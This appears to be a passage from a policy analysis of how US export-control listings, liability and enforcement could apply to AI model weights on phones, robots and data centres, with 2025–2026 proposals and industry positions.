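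BIS has also used the series for AI. In January 2020 it created 0D521 for software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of measured 3D positions). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Geospatial Imagery Software Extended*, BIS reviewed licence applications case by case, and the only licence exception was for US government agencies. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control into a third year. The entry covered training software and did not mention the trained weights, so a new control would have to name them.

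A listing would be more transparent than the letters to Anthropic, because companies could read it in the regulations and would know when it would expire. The one-year term also suits a model that may be ahead of free ones for only a few months. But Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs* notes that companies cannot challenge a classification through the normal appeals process. They can only ask BIS to change the regulation.

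A control that lists models by name is easy to get around, because a developer can release a slightly different model under a new name and a user can fine-tune the listed one. BIS could extend the entry to models derived from the listed model, but it would then have to decide how much retraining makes a new model. The entry could instead describe a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. That would cover models nobody has named yet and exclude text summarisers, but companies would need an agreed test to know whether their models were covered.

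The timing of a listing matters more for devices than for servers, because millions of people might already have a copy of a model when BIS lists it. Exports made before the listing would have been lawful, but taking a phone with the model on it to another country or selling it second-hand could now require a licence. BIS would have to exempt devices already in use, and could prevent the problem only by assessing a model before it shipped.

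### Who would be liable, and what could they do?

BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if the exporter did not know it was breaking the rules. The maximum penalty per violation is roughly $370,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher. A company that shipped 1,000 phones in separate unlicensed exports could in theory face penalties of about $370 million. Knowledge matters mainly in criminal cases and for controls that depend on the user or use.

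BIS has not applied any of these responsibilities to weights, so the next table is a judgement about how they would fall under each design.

| Design | Who would mainly be liable | What would suggest knowledge of diversion | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market exemption | Device maker for a wrong classification; reseller for suspicious sales | A bulk order from a company with no apparent use for phones | Screen business customers; delete installed copies through an update |
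| Secure device | Device maker | A working attack on phones still on sale | Check each device before sending weights; stop shipments until a fix is ready |
| Inventory | Organisation that holds the devices | A missing robot or a broken seal | Screen every buyer; recall robots, but hardly phones |
| Model in a data centre | Developer | A customer who hides its owner or location | Screen accounts; cut off access at once |
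| Named model or ability | Developer; app store or reseller that continues supplying it | Requests for the model from restricted users after BIS has listed it | Remove it from stores; delete installed copies through an update |

The November 2026 rule gives some idea of the checks BIS might expect. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip exporter should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. The exporter must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission.

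A company that sells 1,000 robots to 20 factories could do all of this, but a phone maker could not, because treating every shop customer's silence about their plans as a warning sign would stop sales. The maker could display a notice when the owner first turns on the phone. That might make it harder for the owner to claim ignorance later, but few people would read it.

App stores are better placed than resellers to act on a warning, because they can stop every download of a listed model within hours. A shop that resells phones controls neither the model nor its updates, so it would be fairer to hold it responsible only for what it can see, such as an unusual order or a customer on a sanctions list.

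Officials could not realistically investigate millions of owners who travel with their phones or sell them. They would do better to focus on people who extract weights and sell them, and on companies that buy devices in bulk for that purpose. They can also press other governments, as BIS did in the November rule when it warned that countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls could face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

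Disabling a model remotely needs particular care in machines that move. A phone can lose its text summariser without much harm, but a car or humanoid robot that suddenly loses its model could injure someone. The maker would have to let the machine finish its task safely or switch to a simpler model.

### Proposals and positions in 2025 and 2026

The closest proposal in Congress to a device-security rule concerned chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required exporters of advanced AI chips to include a way to check the chips' location and to report signs of diversion or tampering to BIS. A location check would not find a copied weights file. The Remote Access Security Act covers remote use of hardware, so it does not address copies on devices either.

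The debate over the AI Diffusion Rule was also mainly about chips. The chipmaker Nvidia objected in January 2025 that the rule would control technology already common in consumer hardware. Anthropic supported the rule in its April 2025 comments and asked for tighter limits on unlicensed chip purchases and more money for enforcement.

Supporters of open models have focused on getting more of them made. The ATOM Project, a campaign that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert started in 2025, calls for more American investment in open models, and the White House encouraged such models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A rule that depended on secure hardware would have to exempt published weights, as the 2025 rule did, because secure hardware can't restrict access to a file that anyone can download.

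Security specialists disagree about controls on models. RAND advises keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems, which favours the data-centre design, while the cybersecurity executives who protested in June 2026 thought the government had exaggerated the danger from Anthropic's models. Officials have also disagreed. BIS said its November rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies were divided over issuing it.

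None of these proposals and statements directly addresses weights on consumer devices. Device makers that want a mass-market exemption in any future control could ask for one in their comments on the November rule, which removed the old entry for weights.
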